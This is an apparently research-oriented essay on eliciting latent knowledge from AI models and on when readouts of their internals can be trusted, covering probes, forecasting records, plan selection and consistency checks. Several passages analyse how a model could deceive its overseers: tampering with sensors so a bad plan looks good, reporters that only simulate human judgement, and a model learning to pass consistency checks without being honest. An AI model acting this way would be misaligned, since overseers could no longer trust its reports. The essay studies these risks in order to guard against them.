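*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy these conditions as well as knowledge does. For example, if the prompt mentions a character's opinion, a probe can assign 1 to x⁺ and 0 to x⁻ whenever the character favours "yes", and the reverse whenever the character favours "no". Both terms are then zero for every question, even if the character is always wrong. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods tended to pick out whatever feature was most prominent in the activations.

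Tests on the quirky models showed a similar weakness. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on examples from both Alice and Bob, it recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. They still needed some known answers as labels, because CCS finds a line through the activations but doesn't determine which end means "true".

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues, uses more of what the model has learned. Its method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a logically consistent set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. In the version for large datasets, the pretrained model first labels every example, and the algorithm resolves contradictions. The algorithm then divides the examples into groups and relabels each group using a model trained on the other groups. Further rounds start from the new labels.

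*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several related ones have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. It attributes their success to a preference for simplicity, since the most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description given what the model learned in pretraining.

That explanation also suggests where coherence could fail. The beliefs of a well-informed but mistaken person can also be consistent and easy to predict, and pretraining data contain many human beliefs. If the model can describe human opinion as briefly as the facts, coherence gives no reason to prefer the facts. The successful tests scored the method on questions with correct labels, where the best human answer is also the true one.

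In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built harder tests for both kinds of method, those that use no labels and those trained on easy labelled examples. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on simple number comparisons. Instead of Wen and colleagues' method, they used one that needs less compute. It repeatedly gives the model its own labels as examples, and in earlier work its labels were about as accurate.

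One set of tests used statements by politicians and public figures in which political leaning was a more prominent feature than truth. Each statement had labels for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Most methods sorted the statements by politics even when the prompt asked about accuracy. In another set, the methods had to learn to spot malicious computer commands from unlabelled examples that were 99% or 100% safe, as they might be in practice.

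A third test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method should report high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the value judgements. The value judgements had no known correct answers, so the experimenters could score only whether a method's confidence on them was suitably low. They scored everything else against known labels.

No method was reliable on any of the three challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues chose these challenges because they expect real uncheckable questions to pose them. A readout that has done well only on balanced sets of clear questions has therefore been shown to work only on easier questions than the uncheckable ones it will be used for.

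### Oracles, evaluator labels and a miscalibrated model

Activation oracles can answer some questions that differ in kind from their training, but the researchers testing them already knew the answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on tasks such as classifying text and predicting the words around a set of activations, then asked them about secrets that someone had planted. Even oracles with narrow training generalised to some extent, and adding more varied tasks consistently improved them.

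*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies another difficulty in interpreting such scores. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. If a careful reader of the text could answer the questions, this oracle would score as well as one that reports what else the model represents. Its strategy is close to the human simulator's, since it gives the answer a reader would reach. To detect this, experimenters must ask about something the text doesn't reveal, and they need another source for the correct answer.

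*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, the August 2026 proposal to describe the evaluator in the model's input, includes two small experiments. In one, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Each prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for rejecting it and s for agreeing. At deployment, the prompt described an evaluator with s at zero, a value never used in training.

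Accuracy rose from 51.5% with ordinary training to 73.8%, but in three of the nine training runs the model kept its original tendency to agree with the user. The training rewards also helped the method, because they already favoured the truth in about half the range: whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than agreeing with it. A person facing ELK has no evaluator, even a poor one, who rewards the truth on the questions that matter.

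The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked for unbiased ones. Even-handedness increased from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the 82.0% the model scored before this training. Another language model did the grading, so the score measures that model's judgement. Both experiments tested extrapolation to a better evaluator, not to harder questions. The sums, for example, stayed at one digit, and anyone could check them.

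*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) tested whether a small language model could tell if each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on the model's activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data. At first, this looks like a clear case of knowledge that only a probe can reach.

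Most of that knowledge could be read from the scores that the model gives to every possible word before choosing one. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The score for "yes" was lower relative to "no" when a conclusion was invalid, but never low enough for the model to answer "no". Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81% without any access to its activations. In models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the probe improved on this score difference by only about 0.01.

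Some of the probe's success also came from the wording of the conclusions. A probe that never saw the premises still scored 0.817, because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible. Villuri and colleagues could measure this because they built the task so that every label was exact. They tested transfer to new forms of argument but did not test transfer to arguments too hard for people to judge.

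They also show that, in a related task where the model wrote its own conclusions, crude keyword labelling created the appearance of internal knowledge, which survived tests on new types of argument. Stricter grading cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked. A transfer test can't expose a labelling mistake that also appears in the test labels. A probe validated on a reviewer's verdicts would have the same problem if the reviewer made predictable mistakes in both the training set and the test set.

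### The limit of testing with known answers

All these experiments had to measure accuracy on questions whose correct answers someone could supply, because scoring a readout means comparing its answers with the right ones. The usual solution, which Mallen and colleagues credit to Bowman and colleagues, is called sandwiching. Experimenters train a readout with labels from people who know less than the model, then score it with the help of experts who know more.

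Sandwiching can show that a readout is not simulating the less knowledgeable people. Suppose a readout learns from first-year medical students' labels and then answers questions that the students would get wrong but specialists get right. A simulator of the students would fail, so a readout that passes must be doing something else. It could be a direct translator or a simulator of a specialist. Those two differ only where specialists are wrong, and the experimenters have no better judges to consult there. Experimenters, however skilled, can rule out only simulators of evaluators whose mistakes they can recognise.

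Success across many such experiments would still be some reason for confidence. If readouts trained on students' labels always learned the truth rather than the students' opinions, it would be reasonable to expect something similar from readouts trained on specialists' labels. But each setting provides roughly one observation of how training generalises, no matter how many questions it contains. Even if a method had transferred perfectly in twelve independent settings, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate in such settings would be 22% (1 − 0.05^(1/12)). That limit applies to the uncheckable case only if it resembles the twelve, which is as hard to test as whether accuracy carries over from short-range forecasts to long-range ones, or from planted secrets to goals nobody planted.

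The remaining risk doesn't average out over many questions. Suppose the evidence leaves a 90% chance that a readout is a direct translator and a 10% chance that it is a human simulator. If the model itself is right, there is a 90% chance that the readout will be right on every question where people would be wrong, and a 10% chance that it will be wrong on all of them. Mallen and colleagues point out that a readout can be useful without being especially accurate if its errors differ from those of people and of the model's output. A human simulator doesn't meet this condition because it makes exactly the same errors as people.

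Evidence from models' internals could in principle distinguish models that give identical answers, since they may compute those answers differently. Li and colleagues did this with their bracket classifiers by looking at which brackets the models attended to, using only the ordinary strings on which all the models agreed. Models whose attention tracked nesting were much more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings.

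Someone with an uncheckable claim would want this kind of evidence, but it came from many small models whose behaviour on the new strings the researchers could score. The patterns were also hard to interpret. When the researchers disabled one common type, the models followed the nesting rule more often, so the pattern predicted that models would follow the rule even though it interfered with their doing so. Nobody could have established this without knowing the right answers for the new strings. People who wanted to use a similar sign of honesty on questions that no one can answer would need some other reason to believe that it still indicates honesty there.

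## Relying on a readout to judge plans and long-run consequences

The policy meant to bring benefits in a century and the plan that might tamper with the camera both have low grades for checkability, but for different reasons. Evidence about the policy arrives long after the decision, and the model may also be unable to predict the outcome, so the world link is the weak one. With the plan, the model may already represent the harm, as the SmartVault's predictor does, but people can't safely find out by carrying out the plan, and they usually lack a reliable reading link.

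Better tools for reading models would therefore help more with hidden harm than with distant consequences. Some decisions involve both, such as whether to adopt an AI's plan for running a country's power grid over the next fifty years.

### Forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Few people have scored forecasts made decades ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to judge. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if an agency stops collecting the relevant data.

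In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes.

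The table gives their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Topic and horizon | Share of events that occurred | Score for always forecasting that share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
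| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse for forecasts further ahead partly because more of the events have happened by then, which makes the questions harder. Comparing each score with the baseline in the third column accounts for this. Nobody could have known in advance what share of the events would happen, so beating the baseline takes skill. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error at 25 years was still only half the baseline. On borders, the forecasters' error was a third below the baseline at 5 years but only about an eighth below it at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

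So long-range forecasting is possible on some subjects. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a chance, and they describe the period as calm. The successes on nuclear weapons all depend on nuclear tests by only three countries. More careful work might do better, though, because the forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round every probability to the nearest 10%.

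The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Specialists on nuclear weapons put the chance of a war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. For the next hundred years, the averages were 40% and 42%, so even someone who trusted the specialists because of their record would learn almost nothing more from them than from the others about the long-run risk. The record is also fragile, because one nuclear war before 2007 would have left the specialists with the worse score.

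A small error in an estimated annual probability can become a large error over a century. If the chance of an event is f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ. An annual chance of 0.5% becomes 39% over a century, while 2% becomes 87%. It would take a long time to learn from observation which rate is right. Each year without the event favours the lower rate by a factor of only 0.995/0.98, so it would take almost 200 such years to favour it by 20 to 1.

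### What AI forecasters have shown

AI systems have become good at forecasting events in the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from late 2025, reported that superforecasters were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

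Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it works with superforecasters for paying clients, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the people who made them worked largely alone and rarely updated them. The AI systems may also be copying prices from prediction markets, where people bet on events. When GPT-4.5 was given these prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

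*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this second objection on 527 forecasters, including AI systems and human groups. None beat the market price it had been given, after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't either, so this doesn't show that people forecast better than AI systems. In Metaculus's quarterly contests, which use fresh human forecasts, professionals outscored the AI systems in all four quarters up to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, though the gap in one quarter could have been chance.

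All these scores come from questions that resolve soon. A new system gets a preliminary ForecastBench ranking after about ten days and a full one after 50. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plotted Brier scores against the time left before each event, in intervals as short as three hours, and found that even over short periods, forecasts were generally less accurate the further away the event was. Some models beat the market at the longer lead times but fell behind it close to the event, when the market reacted to news faster than they did.

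A 2026 model's 25-year forecasts can't be scored until 2051. Testing the model on old questions is no substitute, because its training data may contain the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several claims of superhuman forecasting.

Good short-range scores are still some evidence of accuracy at longer ranges. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, accuracy declined more slowly on the subject where specialists already had an advantage at short range. A model that forecasts next month's events better than its rivals will probably do somewhat better over ten years on the same subject, but nobody knows by how much, and estimating its advantage over a century requires extrapolating even further.

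### A faithful readout of a poor forecast

Suppose a model forecasts border changes as well as Tetlock's participants did, and a perfect readout reports its forecasts. When those participants put the chance of a change above 50%, they were right 74% of the time across the three horizons, or odds of about 3 to 1. By the threshold given earlier, such a forecast justifies acting only if the possible loss is less than about three times the benefit. Even an ELK-strength guarantee would not change that, because the model has no better forecast to extract.

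Knowing the model's uncertainty would still help. People might learn that the model gives a policy a 40% chance of working, even though its written answer argued confidently for it. They would also learn of any disaster the model predicts but left out of its answer. Often, though, an accurate readout would show that the model can't predict the outcome, and people would have to decide on other grounds, such as whether they could reverse the policy later.

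### Searching 100,000 plans

When the harm is hidden, the readout could in principle help much more, because the fact people need may already be in the model. How reliable the readout must be depends on how people choose the plan.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidate plans are harmful in ways that people can't see. The readout approves every safe plan and misses one harmful plan in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, and this miss rate is far lower than the error rates of the readouts described so far. On average, one harmful plan will pass. If the readout's misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

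This filter is excellent on average. It judges 99.999% of the plans correctly, and a plan drawn at random from those it approves has about a one in 99,000 chance of being harmful, compared with one in 100 before filtering.

But people generate 100,000 plans to pick the one with the best predicted results, and a harmful plan that passes may well be that one. A plan that shows the camera a picture of the diamond avoids the locks, guards and power cuts that a plan to protect the diamond has to deal with. It can therefore be cheaper, and its predicted video can be flawless. If a harmful plan always looks best when it passes, the search chooses one 63% of the time, more than 60,000 times as often as a random draw would.

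In a less extreme case, the apparent quality of the safe plans follows a bell curve, and that of the harmful plans that pass follows the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. If one such harmful plan is among the 99,000, it ranks first about 1% of the time, which is still about 1,000 times as often as a random draw would pick it. With a shift of four standard deviations, it ranks first about 35% of the time.

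The more candidate plans a search covers, the lower the readout's miss rate has to be. To keep the chance of any harmful plan passing at 1%, the miss rate here would have to be about one in 100,000. Establishing that rate by counting misses would require the readout to catch every one of around 300,000 harmful plans that people had already identified. With ten million candidates, the miss rate would have to be about one in ten million, and the test would take around 30 million harmful plans.

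The search can also grow unintentionally. Suppose engineers receive the 1,000 harmful plans back with the readout's objections and, honestly believing they are fixing the problem, revise each plan up to ten times to get it approved. If the revisions leave the harm in place and each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of passing, about ten harmful plans will pass, and at least one almost certainly will.

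Misses might not be independent. If the readout misses every plan that uses one trick, a search that proposes variations on its most promising candidates will produce more and more plans with that trick. The miss rate measured on the original 100,000 would then be far lower than the rate among the plans the search produces later.

This is one reason Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case. They agree that installing many independent sensors, such as cameras that watch one another, is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it. Sufficiently sophisticated plans might defeat all the sensors, and they think it is dangerous and unstable for people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI system. If the system's plans are chosen for looking good, a bad plan can score well whenever the sensors and the reporter both miss what is wrong with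 it.

ARC also considers avoiding systems that choose plans nobody understands, but it worries that such systems may be so effective that someone will build them anyway.

The search example shows that a readout must be reliable on every plan the search is likely to reach, even if that plan is rare among the candidates. It doesn't show that the method must work for any model, which ARC also requires. Someone using a readout on one well-understood model might reasonably accept a method that may not work on others.

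### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when nothing is hidden and the estimates are unbiased. This happens because some estimates are too high and some too low, and the highest one is more likely to be too high.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives figures for options that are all worth zero, where each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 with three options and by about 2 with 30. With 99,000 options it would be too high by about 4.4, so with ordinary random errors the overestimate grows only slowly as the number of options increases.

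Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, using Bayes' rule. If true values vary around a mean μ with variance τ², and estimates have an error variance of σ², the corrected estimate for an option with estimate V is

μ + (V − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The noisier the estimate, the closer the correction brings it to the mean.

One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* used ten boxes of gold coins to show how this can change a decision. One box held 50 coins and was labeled exactly. The other nine held 45 coins each, but each label included a random error equal to the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice. The highest of these nine labels was 60. If a chooser expects such boxes to hold about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5, the formula reduces the 60 to about 49, and the chooser correctly takes the box with 50.

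Someone choosing a plan would need to know how often plans that look this good and pass the readout turn out to be harmful, and nobody can count that without recognising the harmful ones. Another reader raised the same difficulty about ordinary decisions, where it isn't obvious which prior to use. A mistake can also be much worse than in the dice example, where an unlucky chooser of boxes loses a few coins. Approving one harmful plan can do damage that far exceeds the gain from choosing the best plan over an average one.

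Economists can sometimes do without a prior by estimating the winning option's value from data not used to choose it. *Cross-fitting* does this by splitting the data, using one part to choose and the other to estimate, then swapping their roles. In *Valuing Winners* (2026), it worked best when the options were similar, while other methods did better when the options differed more. The equivalent for plans would be to judge the chosen plan again with a readout that the search did not use. As with a second laboratory test, this would help only to the extent that the two readouts make different mistakes.

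### Errors without a deceiver

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an important advantage of microscope AI is that the model has no incentive to mislead people, because it produces outputs without taking into account how people will use them. A system that chooses its answers for their effects may manipulate its readers. Byrnes wanted people to build the tools for reading the model separately, so that training would never reward it for influencing its readers. Others have argued on similar grounds that a microscope's errors need not be adversarial, meaning placed where they do the most damage.

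LawZero's *The Scientist AI* is a recent version of the idea. LawZero wants to build a highly intelligent system with no goals of its own. Its training is meant to have "consequence invariance", which means the system gets no feedback about the later effects of its outputs.

If these proposals work, they remove one serious source of error. A model optimizing for a harmful plan's success could make the plan look safe to the readout, and the miss rate would then depend on how well the model could do this. Without such a model, harmful plans should be rarer among the candidates, and the readout should catch a larger share of them. Byrnes himself was unsure whether a capable enough model can be trained safely, so this benefit is uncertain.

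But the calculation for the 100,000 plans assumed only that the readout is sometimes wrong and that the search keeps the plans that pass. It didn't require anyone to be trying to deceive. Any method that ranks plans by a fallible score will favour the ones the score overrates, just as the chooser favoured the box labelled 60, even though the error in its label came from a roll of dice.

People can run such a search themselves. A government might invite a thousand engineering firms to submit a hundred designs each for a flood barrier. Officials then use a microscope model to read out whether each design would hold, discard those it marks as unsafe, and choose the cheapest of the rest. A design that leaves out an expensive but necessary part will be among the cheapest. If the readout misses the flaw in just one such design, the officials may well choose it, although neither the model nor the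 firm meant to mislead them.

LawZero's design pairs a generator, which proposes ideas, with a neutral estimator that judges them. If people asked for thousands of plans and kept the one the estimator scored highest, they would be selecting for the estimator's errors, even if neither part had any goals. Consequence invariance would not prevent this, because it is a property of the system's training and the selection would happen afterwards, when people use the system.

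The objection is strongest where people search very little. If a ministry writes one plan for its own reasons and then checks a microscope model's readout for dangers it overlooked, the readout's errors are nearly independent of that plan. People can then reasonably use the miss rate measured on similar plans in the ordinary calculation. The readout becomes much less trustworthy if the ministry keeps rewriting the plan until the readout shows no danger.

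### When average accuracy is enough

When a search considers only a few candidates, even the worst kind of selection may be acceptable. If a share h of N candidate plans is harmful and the readout misses a share m of harmful plans, the chance that at least one harmful plan passes is at most N × h × m. With 1% of plans harmful and a miss rate of one in 1,000, that bound is N/100,000, or one in 5,000 for 20 candidates. The chance of choosing a harmful plan can't exceed this bound, even if the harmful plan always looks best.

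Suppose a harmful plan would do 1,000 times as much harm as a safe plan would do good. The action threshold then allows about a one in 1,000 chance of harm, so people could safely let the search choose among up to about 100 candidates. If the possible loss were ten times the gain, they could allow about 9,000 candidates. When mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, as in choosing the layout of a shop, it may be reasonable to search over many thousands of plans even with a mediocre readout.

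People can also weaken the selection by drawing at random from the approved plans. The chance of harm then stays at about one in 99,000 however many candidates there are, but they give up most of the benefit of searching. A compromise is to draw at random from the best-looking 1%, or about 990 plans in the example. Even if every harmful plan that passes is among them, the chance of drawing one is about 0.1%. The chosen plan would still look better than 99% of the others.

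In their correction to the 2006 paper, Smith and Winkler report that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, because small errors are then less likely to determine which option is chosen. If people can verify that one plan is far cheaper and faster than its rivals, they needn't worry much about small errors in its estimated cost. They should still worry about hidden harm, since the plan may be cheaper and faster because it causes that harm.

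All of this relies on an estimate of the miss rate that holds for the plans being judged. A human simulator misses 100% of the plans that fool people, so having few candidates reduces the risk only if few of them would fool people. Plans written by people who understand them are less likely to do so.

### The cost of using only checkable measures

Paul Christiano argued in his 2020 essay on inaccessible information that choosing plans only by results people can measure, and refusing to rely on any claim they can't check, also has drawbacks, even though it may seem safest. He asked readers to imagine a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, showing two versions of something to different customers and keeping whichever scores better on an easily measured target.

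Such a company, he wrote, would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers would lose goodwill, and its research would stall. It would also get into trouble with regulators and struggle to hire people. Each decision might still look good on its own. Suppose each change the company accepts raises sales by 1% but reduces goodwill, which it doesn't measure, by 2%. After 50 changes, sales would be up by 64% and goodwill down by 64%, and sales would probably soon fall too.

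This is a search for high scores on measurements that are accurate but incomplete. Managers at real companies avoid the worst results by using judgement. An experienced engineer may veto a profitable change because she feels the code will be hard to maintain. That feeling is the kind of complex intuition whose failures Christiano worried about, yet a company that ignored it would do worse. Her intuition works tolerably well partly because she reviews a few changes a week, and nobody generates thousands of alternatives to find the one she likes best.

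Christiano worried more about competition. If some AI systems could plan using everything they know, while people could direct their own systems only towards things people can measure, people might lose control of most resources. He thought they would be at a disadvantage because human flourishing depends on one particular quantity that people may be unable to access, while a dangerous system needs only some accessible goal that benefits from gaining influence. The argument assumes that someone builds systems with such ambitious goals. Without them, he thought, relying on checkable measures would be more a missed opportunity than a danger.

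He also suggested a way to avoid forecasting the distant future. People could ask which plan would put them in a good position next year, with resources, safety and the freedom to change course, and postpone later decisions. This forecast is much easier, but whether people are really in a good position depends on facts they may not be able to see, such as whether someone is manipulating them or has tampered with their sensors. So people would still need a readout they can trust about the present.

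## Making an uncheckable claim partly checkable

People who can't test a claim directly can still test its early consequences, compare it with other claims, or limit how much depends on it. Each method catches only some errors.

### Staged and reversible trials

Suppose a readout from a model of soils and rivers reports that a new irrigation scheme will raise a region's harvests for a century. Nobody can check that before deciding. But if the claim is true, the soil should not become saltier in the first few years, and the water table should stay below a certain depth. A government can test these early consequences in stages:

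1. Before work starts, write down what the claim implies for the first stage and which results would end the trial.
2. Begin with the smallest area that could show a difference, and keep the means to undo the work.
3. Have people who don't rely on the model take the measurements.
4. Stop if the results differ from the prediction. Otherwise enlarge the scheme and make new predictions for the next stage.

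Suppose the scheme has an 80% chance of being sound, and that the first predictions come true for 90% of sound schemes and 30% of unsound ones. If the predictions come true, the chance that the scheme is sound rises to 92%, and if they fail, it falls to 36%. If the first stage covers 1% of the land and the damage stays there, an unsound scheme ruins at most that 1%.

A trial catches mistakes that show up early and on a small scale. It misses harm that takes decades to appear, such as salt that builds up too slowly to measure in five years. It can also miss harm that appears only at full scale, as when a river can supply a few farms but not all of them. When a trial can't detect the harm, sound and unsound plans are equally likely to pass, so passing adds no evidence. Further stages help detect harm that depends on scale but do little to detect delayed harm. If an AI system chose the plan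 because people would approve of it, a harmful plan may look attractive partly because it performs well during the trial.

### Independent sensors

A trial is only as reliable as its measurements. The owner of the SmartVault could add a scale under the diamond, a heat sensor and a guard who looks into the room. The sensors should work on different physical principles and have separate power and data lines. Different people should oversee them and investigate any conflicting readings.

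Using several sensors catches tampering that affects only some of them. If each of three sensors misses an act of tampering 10% of the time, and the misses are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if 2% of tampering attempts reach a computer that collects all three readings, the combined miss rate is about 2.1%, and a fourth sensor connected to the same computer would hardly reduce it.

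Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on independent sensors, partly because any success would be "at best an empirical contingency". Whether a set of sensors is enough depends on which plans the system can find, which can change as the system improves. The readings may not show when the sensors are no longer enough, because tampering that fools every sensor produces the same readings as no tampering.

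Their other objection is that the owner would need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system itself. The system searches for plans that produce good readings, so each new sensor is one more thing for a plan to get around.

This second objection is much weaker when nobody is searching for plans that produce good readings. A city that builds a flood barrier to its own engineers' design has to worry about rust and lightning damaging its gauges, and extra gauges help with both. But sensors can measure a plan's effects only once it is under way, so they are most useful when people can still reverse it.

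### Consistency checks

People can test some forecasts before the events happen by comparing the forecasts with one another. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed this for models whose answers nobody can mark as right or wrong. The tester picks a rule that the true answers must obey, asks the model related questions and looks for violations. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

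Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win. Yet the engine's rating, which runs from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An amateur can therefore show that the engine has made a mistake. An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

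The same kind of check works for probabilities. Suppose a city is worried about its flood barrier. Let A be the event that the sea rises by more than half a metre by 2100, and B the event that the water comes over the barrier by then. A readout gives these probabilities:

- A: 60%
- B, if A happens: 50%
- both A and B: 45%

The third figure should be 30%, the product of the first two. Someone who could bet at the model's probabilities would profit whatever happened. In the table, each full ticket pays $1 if its event occurs, and the bettor gets a refund on the second bet if A does not happen.

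| Bet | A does not happen | A happens without B | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy half a ticket on A for $0.30 | −$0.30 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| Buy a ticket on B, if A happens, for $0.50 | $0 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Sell a ticket on both for $0.45 | +$0.45 | +$0.45 | −$0.55 |
| Total | +$0.15 | +$0.15 | +$0.15 |

A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book, and it exists only if the probabilities conflict. The city could remove the conflict by lowering the 45% to 30%, raising the 50% to 75%, or raising the 60% to 90%. The arithmetic doesn't show which change is right, so the city still doesn't know whether the chance of both events is 30%, 45% or something else.

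The readout would have passed with forecasts of 60%, 50% and 30%. It would also have passed with 10%, 10% and 1%, and the two sets can't both be right. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a forecaster is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly consistent.

### What consistency reveals about accuracy

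More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of language models against ten rules. Violations of the rule in the flood example had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Other rules were much less informative. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Part of the relationship arises because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

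When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove conflicts under one consistency rule, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent under other rules. Training for accuracy seems to help consistency somewhat more. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a small model trained to forecast had 15% smaller violations of the same ten rules overall, although it became less consistent about events and their opposites.

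Recent models still often make conflicting forecasts. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for 14 linked forecasts about a share's return the next day. The profit a bettor could guarantee ranged from 0.2 cents to about 20 cents per dollar staked, and the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.91. Measuring consistency doesn't require outcomes, so they could also score forecasts for trading days two, five and ten years away.

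A tester should ask the questions in separate sessions, because a model that sees them together can make its answers add up without knowing anything more about the share. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to the most consistent model at once, nearly all the remaining conflict between its answers disappeared. Easy checks also reveal little. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, most models scored very well on two simple rules about the outcomes of a single event, whereas Andrews and Sarkar found more conflict when their questions linked several days or two shares.

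Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show that forecasts can become less accurate even when they are made perfectly consistent. They had a language model without special training reconcile conflicting forecasts from GPT-5.1. It removed every inconsistency but increased the forecasting error by 4%. A model they trained for the task reduced the error by 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. A version of this model without access to the reasoning behind each forecast reduced the error by only 2.7%. People reconciling probabilities read from a model's activations may be in a similar position, because those probabilities come with no reasoning.

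People can still use a persistent conflict to identify which claims to distrust. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models and found that persistent inconsistency was limited to particular questions and was a sign of error on them. The city should therefore be wary of all three flood forecasts until it has looked for other evidence.

Consistency checks miss any error that fits a coherent but false picture of the world. They may also miss errors in reading the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Such a probe might pass many consistency checks because plausible stories tend to be consistent.

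### Training a model to pass the checks

Christiano argued in 2020 that a model trained against such checks could learn to pass them without becoming honest. Suppose developers reward a model for correct answers to questions they can check and for consistent, plausible answers to the rest. Because they can calculate this reward, a capable model can learn to predict it and give whichever answer will earn the most. That answer is usually true when the developers can check it, but otherwise it only has to seem consistent and plausible.

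This dishonest policy may also be simpler than honest reporting, because it reuses the model's knowledge of the world and of its own training and doesn't need an extra mechanism for describing what the model represents. Christiano acknowledged that consistency checks complicate the argument a little, but expected a sufficiently capable model to pass whatever checks its developers used. Such a model would be an evaluation simulator, with the consistency checker as part of the evaluator it simulates.

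*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to assign opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Since the probe is trained to do this, passing the same check afterwards is weak evidence that it has found knowledge.

The argument is weaker for a readout that nobody trained on the checks. Suppose researchers fit a probe to separate true from false statements, using only statements that people can verify, then test it on an unverifiable statement, its negation and its consequences. If the answers are consistent, that can't be because the probe was rewarded for passing the test. The answers may reflect a single account of the situation, which is some evidence in the probe's favour.

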